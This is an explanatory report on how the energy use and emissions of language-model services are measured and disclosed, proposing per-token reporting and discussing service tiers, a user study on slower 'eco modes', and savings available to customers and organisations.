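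Suppose a data centre draws 10 MW day and night, or 240 MWh a day, and its owner buys the same amount of solar power, which arrives at 30 MW for eight hours a day. Under the annual method, the owner reports zero market-based emissions. Under the hourly method, the owner can count only 10 MW in each of the eight sunny hours, or 80 MWh. At an assumed 400 g/kWh, the owner reports 64 tonnes of emissions a day for the other 160 MWh. If the grid average is also 400 g/kWh, the location-based total is 96 tonnes a day under either method.

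The revision was due to be finished in 2027, so the 2026 reports follow the old rules. The new rules would make claims about clean power more believable, but wouldn't show how much electricity an answer takes.

The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity specification (SCI) gets closer to the individual answer. It gives a rate instead of a total:

> SCI = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ functional unit

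The *functional unit* is whatever the software delivers, such as a request or a thousand tokens. For the 300-token answer in the first worked example, the formula gives (0.000195 kWh × 380 g/kWh + 0.0007 g) ÷ 0.3 thousand tokens, or 0.25 g per thousand tokens. Companies have to use location-based carbon intensity, so they can't lower the score by buying certificates or offsets. The foundation has also written a version for AI, which treats building a model separately from using it.

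A score like this could allow fair comparisons if all providers used the same unit and test conditions. Providers currently don't have to publish a score, and one can base its score on a fully loaded server while another uses a whole day's traffic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers dashboards that estimate emissions by account, service and region. The dashboards help customers see which part of their cloud use causes the most emissions. They are less useful for choosing a language model, because a service's total usually combines several models and doesn't show how many tokens each produced. Customers who buy tokens directly from a model developer don't get the cloud company's dashboard for those tokens.

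António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged AI companies in June 2026 to disclose their full energy, water and land use. Borenstein and McDermott reported that a clean AI pledge followed at the November climate talks. Such a pledge would help customers choose between services only if it led companies to publish measurements for each service.

### Why the totals cannot rank two services

Suppose two companies run the same 32-billion-parameter model in the same building, and each uses 10 MWh a day. One usually batches 64 requests and the other 16. Verma measured 0.30 joules per output token for Qwen3-32B at a batch size of 64, and 0.88 at 16. The first company therefore produces almost three times as much text with the same electricity, but both report the same energy, emissions and PUE.

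Reserve servers are just as hard to detect from a company's total energy use. If that total rises by 20%, the company may have gained customers, or it may have bought more servers for peak hours and left them idle the rest of the day. An outsider would need the number of tokens as well as the energy to tell which.

A published figure per query doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose service A reports 0.2 Wh for its median query and service B reports 0.3 Wh, but A's answers average 200 tokens and B's average 600. Ignoring prompts, A uses 1 Wh per thousand tokens and B uses 0.5. A customer who needs 500-token answers would use twice as much energy with A, even though A reports the lower figure. Google published its figure for Gemini without text lengths, so it has the same limitation.

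### A minimum disclosure

Five items would make most of these comparisons possible. The numbers in the table are invented, but plausible for a large model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Energy per thousand tokens, for each model version and service tier | Standard tier: new input 0.2 Wh, cached input 0.01 Wh, output 0.4 Wh. Fast tier: 0.2, 0.01 and 1.6 Wh |
| Lengths of prompts and answers | Median, mean, 90th and 99th percentiles, counting hidden reasoning |
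| Idle share | 12% of the energy goes to machines that are ready but not working |
| PUE | 1.12, averaged over the sites that run the model |
| Carbon intensity | 350 g/kWh location-based, 90 g/kWh market-based |

The energy per token should include everything from the chips to the cooling, as well as idle machines. The idle share and PUE show how much of that energy is not used for computing. A customer can multiply the per-token rates by its own token counts. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the standard tier uses 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 Wh and the fast tier uses 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 Wh. A typical coding-agent call, with 5,000 new input tokens, 63,000 cached ones and 247 output tokens, uses about 1.7 Wh on the standard tier.

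Useful reporting would give a separate rate for each service tier, because providers run smaller batches when they sell extra speed. A single average would assign some of the fast customers' energy to the slow ones. Each model version also needs its own rate, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. When Sustainable AI Group tested its CLEER estimates with companies including Etsy, one practical question it had to settle was how to handle model versions.

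Providers that run prefill and decode on separate machines can meter the two stages directly. Others can record total energy and token counts for each hour and find the rates that best fit

> energy = idle energy + a × new input tokens + b × cached input tokens + c × output tokens

where a, b and c are the rates for the three kinds of token before the provider adds a share of the idle energy. This is only an approximation, because a token costs more when its request has a long context. A provider with many long agent sessions could publish one set of rates for contexts below 10,000 tokens and another for longer ones.

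The list leaves out batch size because half-empty batches raise the energy per token, so a fleet-wide average already reflects it. It also leaves out carbon per query, which customers can calculate from the rates and the carbon intensity. Embodied emissions would be useful on a separate line, but estimates vary so widely that including them in the main figure would make it less comparable.

### Trade secrets

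Providers could object that reporting energy per token would help competitors work out a model's size or running cost. The figure alone may not reveal a model's size, because batch size also affects it. In Verma's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model at batch size 16 used 0.29 joules per token, and a 32-billion-parameter model at batch size 64 used 0.30. But the objection has some force, especially for a new model, because a competitor could combine the figure with the price, the speed and a good guess about the hardware.

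Reporting ranges instead of exact figures would protect most of the sensitive detail. CLEER's estimates differ more than 30-fold between models for the same task. If each band's upper limit were 1.5 times its lower limit, nine bands would cover a 38-fold range. Customers could still tell an efficient model from a wasteful one, but competitors would learn the figure only to within 50%. A provider could also delay publication by three months and give exact numbers to an auditor. DeepSeek has already published its server counts and daily token totals, so some companies evidently think the risk is small.

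### Gaming the figures

If providers published only energy per token, they could improve that figure by making answers longer, even though total energy would rise, as it did in Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests. Publishing the distribution of answer lengths would expose this.

The amount of text in a token varies between models. If one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,300, and both use the same energy per token, the second uses 30% more energy for that text. Providers should therefore also publish how many tokens their model needs for a standard set of sample texts in several languages.

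A provider could also measure only its best data centres or busiest hours. An auditor can check for this by comparing the published rates with electricity meter readings. Suppose a provider reports an average of 0.5 Wh per thousand tokens and its billing records show a trillion tokens a day. Its service should then use 500 MWh a day. If the meters on the machines assigned to the service show 800 MWh, the provider has to explain the other 300 MWh. Only the auditor needs the token total for this calculation.

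SB 253 already requires outside checks of this kind, though CARB waived them in the first year. An auditor for AI services would also need access to scheduling records, which show when machines moved between serving, training and research. Otherwise a provider could make its service look efficient by counting idle machines as research machines.

### Averages and cost

Separate rates for input and output would answer much of Oviedo and colleagues' objection to a single representative query, because separate rates account for differences in length. To show the effect of operating conditions, a provider can publish a range alongside the average, such as the 10th to 90th percentile across hours and sites. Google's best data centres use noticeably less energy per prompt than its fleet average, so a single figure would hide this difference even within one well-run company.

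The range would still not exactly describe any one customer's use. A large customer could ask for figures based on its own traffic, though those figures would depend on the other customers who share its batches.

The cost of measuring depends on the size of the company. Providers that charge by the token already count tokens, and Google has shown that a large company can measure power at every machine. A small host may have only the GPUs' own power readings, and would need to measure the power used by the rest of the server once and correct the GPU readings to include it. A law could apply first to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the threshold in SB 253, and let smaller ones use corrected GPU readings.

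Maura Hodge, the US sustainability leader at the accounting firm KPMG, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standard way yet to measure emissions from training models or making AI hardware. A first reporting rule could avoid both problems by covering only the electricity used to serve requests.

### Who should supply the data for rented machines?

An AI company that rents its servers may not be able to see how much electricity they use. The simplest fix is to require the data centre's owner to give each large tenant the metered energy use of its machines, along with the building's PUE and the carbon intensity of its electricity. The tenant can then divide the energy by its own token counts, so each company reports what it knows first-hand.

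This arrangement might also stand up better in a US court. Energy per token is a fact about a company's own service, and customers who pay for tokens have a commercial interest in it. Judges could therefore see reporting it as closer to Scope 1 and 2 than to Scope 3. No court has ruled on such a requirement, and the recent case depended more on investors' interests than on customers'. A state would also want evidence that the reports reduce emissions, like the studies that found a 7% to 8% drop and helped California defend Scope 1 and 2 reporting. Nobody has measured the effect of per-token reporting, because no large provider has had to do it.

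## What can customers and individual users do?

Companies that rent GPUs run the service themselves, so they can change almost everything that affects its footprint. Companies that buy tokens choose the model, the length of the text and how quickly they need the response. People who use a chat app control little beyond what they ask for, and asking ten ordinary questions a day causes less than half a kilogram of CO2 equivalent a year. Organisations that run their own servers or use coding agents heavily can make larger savings.

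### Renting GPUs

A company that rents GPUs should first find out how many requests its replica usually handles at once. If several teams rent GPUs separately for the same model, they can share one replica and fill its batch, which can bring the three- to fivefold saving that Chung and colleagues measured. If the shared replica still rarely handles more than two or three requests at a time, the company would probably use less energy by buying tokens for the same open model from a host with many customers.

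Customers can also check for idle servers. A company that rents an eight-GPU server all week but uses it for only 50 hours leaves it idle for the other 118. At the idle draw of 2.7 kW used earlier and a PUE of 1.2, the server uses about 20 MWh a year while idle, which causes 7.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent at 380 g/kWh. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each GPU, the idle hours also cost about $1,900 a week, so the company has a good reason to return the server every evening. Emissions fall only if the cloud company then switches the server off or rents it to someone who would otherwise have needed another machine.

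The choice of region can matter more than either. A busy server of this type uses about 75 MWh a year, including building overhead. Its annual emissions are 28.5 tonnes at 380 g/kWh, but only 2.5 tonnes at France's average of 33 g/kWh. A renter has to choose the region only once, without rerouting work from hour to hour as the grid changes.

### Choosing a model and limiting its output

Customers can save a lot of energy by using a smaller model. Willison quotes journalists' estimates of 114 joules per response for Llama 3.1 8B and 6,706 joules for Llama 3.1 405B, about 59 times as much.

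Customers don't know the size of closed models, so they may use price as a guide to energy use. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20. With a gap that wide, the cheaper model very probably uses less energy. Price is less reliable overall. In about one in five comparisons that Sustainable AI Group made using its CLEER estimates, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use. A promotional discount, such as the one OpenAI offered on GPT-5.6 Sol, also lowers the price without changing the energy used.

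A larger model may also need fewer tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, despite its higher price per token, because it wrote substantially less. CLEER's estimates for large and light models differ nearly fourfold, so a large model would have to finish a task with about a quarter of the tokens to match a light one. Customers can test this by running both models on a sample of their own work and counting all the tokens used per finished task, including those from failed attempts.

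Reasoning effort is often the easiest setting to change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max, and a customer can use the lowest one that gives good enough results. The model can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 3.91 Wh for 5,000 tokens. If energy grew in proportion to length, a 128,000-token response would use about 100 Wh, as much as 320 ordinary queries.

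Customers can prevent overly long answers by asking for a short answer and setting a lower output limit as a safeguard. The limit alone works less well because it cuts the answer off without making the model more concise, and if the customer has to ask again, the first attempt is wasted.

Buyers can also put fixed instructions and documents at the start of a prompt and anything that changes at the end, so that the provider can reuse its cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text and 0.1 times to reuse it. Caching therefore saves money from the second request, since two requests that share a long opening cost 1.35 times the normal price of that text instead of 2 times.

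### Slower and faster service tiers

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same models at several speeds. Their guides, including Google's *Flex inference*, Anthropic's *Batch processing*, Anthropic's *Fast mode* and OpenAI's *Fast mode*, gave these terms in late 2026:

| Tier | Providers | Price compared with standard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | All three | Half | Up to 24 hours at Anthropic and Google |
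| Flex | Google, OpenAI | Half | Slower and sometimes unavailable; Google aims for 1 to 15 minutes |
| Priority | Google | 75% to 100% more | Seconds, with high reliability |
| Fast | Anthropic, OpenAI | Usually double | Up to 2.5 times as fast |

Batch requests can wait, so a provider can use them to fill quiet hours or spare room in a running batch. Anthropic finishes most batch jobs within an hour, which suggests that it often runs them during short dips in demand instead of waiting for night.

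Batch requests are half price, but they may save less than half the energy. In the earlier examples, using larger batches and using idle servers each saved only about a quarter. Customers can lose that saving if their requests stop using the cache. Anthropic processes batch requests in any order and reports typical cache hit rates of 30% to 98%. By the earlier estimate, losing the cache would raise the energy use of a coding-agent call with a 68,000-token prompt more than fivefold.

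*Flex* requests get an answer in the same connection, so they suit background agents that need each result before the next step. Loher and Harrirou announced Google's version in April 2026, in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*. It runs on off-peak capacity, which lets Google earn money from machines it keeps for peaks, but Google can interrupt or drop these requests when standard traffic surges. If it drops a request partway through, the energy already used is wasted and the customer has to try again.

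*Fast* modes probably use smaller batches. Anthropic describes its version as the same model in a configuration that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency", without explaining the configuration. The 70-billion-parameter example gives a rough idea of the effect. It assumes eight H100s, contexts of 1,000 tokens and 3.2 milliseconds of communication per step:

| Time between tokens | Largest batch | GPU time per token | Energy per token |
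|---|---|---|---|
| 27 ms | 1,740 | 0.12 ms | 0.12 J |
| 11 ms | 410 | 0.21 ms | 0.14 J |
| 6 ms | 16 | 3.0 ms | 0.8 J |

Making the text arrive 2.5 times as fast, as in the second row, means cutting the batch by about three quarters. This raises GPU time per token by 70% but energy by less than a fifth. Speeding up further, from 11 to 6 milliseconds, raises energy almost sixfold. A fast mode could therefore use slightly more energy than the standard service or several times as much, depending on how fast the standard service already is. Providers can also increase speed with newer chips or speculative decoding, which may not require a smaller batch.

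Customers cannot tell these cases apart by price. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic charged up to six times the standard rate at launch for a 2.5-fold speed-up. It now charges double for the same speed-up on Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises steadier speed even at peak demand, and providing it may also require more spare capacity. Anthropic keeps separate prompt caches for fast and standard requests, so a programmer who switches to fast mode in the middle of a long session makes the model reprocess the whole conversation. It is better to switch at the start.

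OpenAI sells an even faster tier, Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard rate, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. The estimates for GPUs don't apply to this hardware.

The three companies' guides don't give energy use or typical batch sizes for any of these tiers. A customer can reasonably expect batch and flex requests to use less energy than standard ones, and fast requests to use more, but can't tell by how much.

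### Would people accept slower answers?

In *When LLMs Slow Down* (August 2026), Kim, Lin and colleagues tested whether students would wait longer for answers to reduce emissions. The participants were 89 computer science students, aged 18 to 24, in a compulsory ethics course at a US university. They used a working chat interface with a default setting and five slower "eco modes". The interface showed the delay and estimated emissions of each answer, and compared a year's savings with everyday activities such as driving a car. For each mode, students said whether they preferred it to the default and how satisfied they were.

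The researchers set the delays by simulating Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, on different numbers of GPUs and at different batch sizes. For every eco mode, they also assumed that the request went from the United States to Europe, which added 0.15 seconds and cut carbon intensity from 380 to 295 g/kWh.

Their settings make it possible to calculate the GPU time for each request. Mode 5 uses half as many GPUs as the default, takes 10.3 times as long per token and shares that time among 128 requests:

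> 0.5 × 10.3 ÷ 128 = 0.04, or 4% of the default's GPU time per request

| Mode | GPUs | Batch size | Time per token | GPU time per request | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 1× | 100% | Not given |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.9× | 95% | 3.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.8× | 23% | 3.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 4.8× | 7.5% | 2.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 6.0× | 4.7% | 2.35 |
| 5 | 2 | 128 | 10.3× | 4.0% | 2.06 |

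Students chose mode 1 over the default about 45% of the time, but mode 5 less than 5% of the time. Noticing the carbon saving raised the odds of choosing an eco mode almost fourfold, while noticing the delay cut them by about 80%. Students with strong environmental values were more willing to use mode 1, but they too gave up on the slowest modes. Most students (65%) said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly, while 22% said they were likely to.

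Mode 1, the most popular, saved only 5% of GPU time and nearly doubled the time per token. Most of its carbon reduction came from cleaner electricity, which a provider could have offered on its own with a delay of only 0.15 seconds. Mode 3 achieved most of the possible GPU saving with less than half the delay of mode 5.

The large percentages also depend on the default, a simulated batch of one on four GPUs, which isn't how large services run. If a service already used mode 4's settings, switching to mode 5 would cut GPU time per request by only 14% and make each token take 1.7 times as long. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real data centres use far more complex batching, and present their results as a general trend.

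Their estimate in grams is harder to accept. They report that mode 1 saves about 12 g of CO2 per query. Its lower GPU time and carbon intensity together cut emissions by about 27%, so the default would have to emit around 45 g per query, which corresponds to nearly 120 Wh of electricity. The claimed saving is a hundred times the 0.12 g that Oviedo and colleagues' median query on a busy service emits at the same carbon intensity.

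The reactions to waiting are better evidence, because the students experienced real delays. Some answers took up to 252 seconds, and students had no button to stop them, which probably made the slow modes less popular. The students also had no financial reason to wait, whereas customers of batch and flex tiers pay half price and often have work that isn't urgent. On the other hand, students in an ethics course may have felt they ought to choose the greener option.

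### How much one person can save

ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), an Associated Press story, collects experts' advice for individuals, which is mostly to use AI less. Sasha Luccioni of Sustainable AI Group suggests not using it for calculations, directions, shop opening hours or recipes. Other advice is to keep prompts short and leave out polite phrases.

Leaving out "please" saves almost no energy. At the earlier estimate of 0.08 joules per prompt token, three polite words use about 0.3 joules, while an ordinary query uses about 1,100. Sending "thank you" as a separate message uses more energy because the model generates another answer. Asking for a shorter answer saves much more than trimming a short prompt.

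Ten ordinary queries a day, at 0.31 Wh each, use 1.1 kWh a year and cause 0.43 kg of emissions at 380 g/kWh. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 4.6 tonnes a year for a typical car, so giving up these queries would save about a ten-thousandth as much as giving up the car. Some personal uses take much more energy, though. The Associated Press story compares a text answer to running an efficient light bulb for two and a half minutes, and a complex AI video to running it for 42 hours, about a thousand times as long.

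Coding agents can also use far more energy. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates it from the token counts of its author's own Claude Code sessions, using published energy factors. It puts the median session at about 0.6 kWh and an average day at 3 kWh, as much as nearly 10,000 ordinary queries. The daily figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, mainly because nobody outside the provider knows how much energy it takes to reuse cached text. It may still be too high, since the median session's 0.6 kWh would cover 200 typical Copilot messages at the earlier estimate of 3 Wh each. Even a tenth of the daily figure would far exceed most people's chat use.

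Heavy agent users can therefore save more than casual users by choosing a smaller model, lowering the reasoning effort and stopping an agent that keeps failing. But individuals can't easily avoid AI that companies add to products they already use, a practice Luccioni calls a "bait-and-switch".

### What an organisation can set or ask for

An employer can change the settings for everyone at once. If 1,000 programmers each used 0.3 kWh per working day, a tenth of the Skeptical Science figure, their use over 230 working days would emit about 26 tonnes at 380 g/kWh. Better default settings that cut this by a quarter would avoid 6.6 tonnes a year, as much as if 15,000 people each gave up ten chat queries a day.

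Some of these settings already exist. Anthropic keeps fast mode off for team and enterprise customers until an administrator enables it, and administrators can also require users to turn it on again in each session. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, lets its staff use OpenAI's Flex tier by adding "-flex" to a model's name. Staff don't need to learn how the tier works to save money on work that can wait.

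Organisations can also make disclosure a condition of buying. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Key Reports & Publications on Green AI* summarises UN guidelines from June 2025 for public procurement, which recommend criteria such as power and water efficiency, computing equipment efficiency and cooling performance. These criteria suit governments that buy servers or data-centre space, but those that buy tokens also need the per-token figures proposed earlier as a minimum disclosure.

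ITK Dev's *Project*, a proposal for making users more aware of AI's climate impact, asks providers to include an energy estimate with every response, and says even anonymised averages would help. This should be technically simple because providers already return the token count and service tier with each response. They could multiply the token count by a published average energy per token for that tier.

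A small customer has little power to demand such figures, and a provider may prefer to lose the sale rather than disclose them. Governments and large companies have more influence, especially if they ask for the same figures and give them significant weight when comparing bids. A contract can also require the supplier to report again after each change of model, because the figures given at signing may soon be out of date.

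Disclosure cuts emissions only if buyers then choose the more efficient service, and many will care more about quality and price. But buyers can't make that choice without the figures. Ana Pinheiro Privette, a former sustainability official at Amazon Web Services, told the Associated Press that "if there's no transparency, we have no choice". An organisation with a large AI budget is likely to achieve more by asking for these figures than by asking its staff to write shorter prompts, and it can reduce its own use in the meantime.
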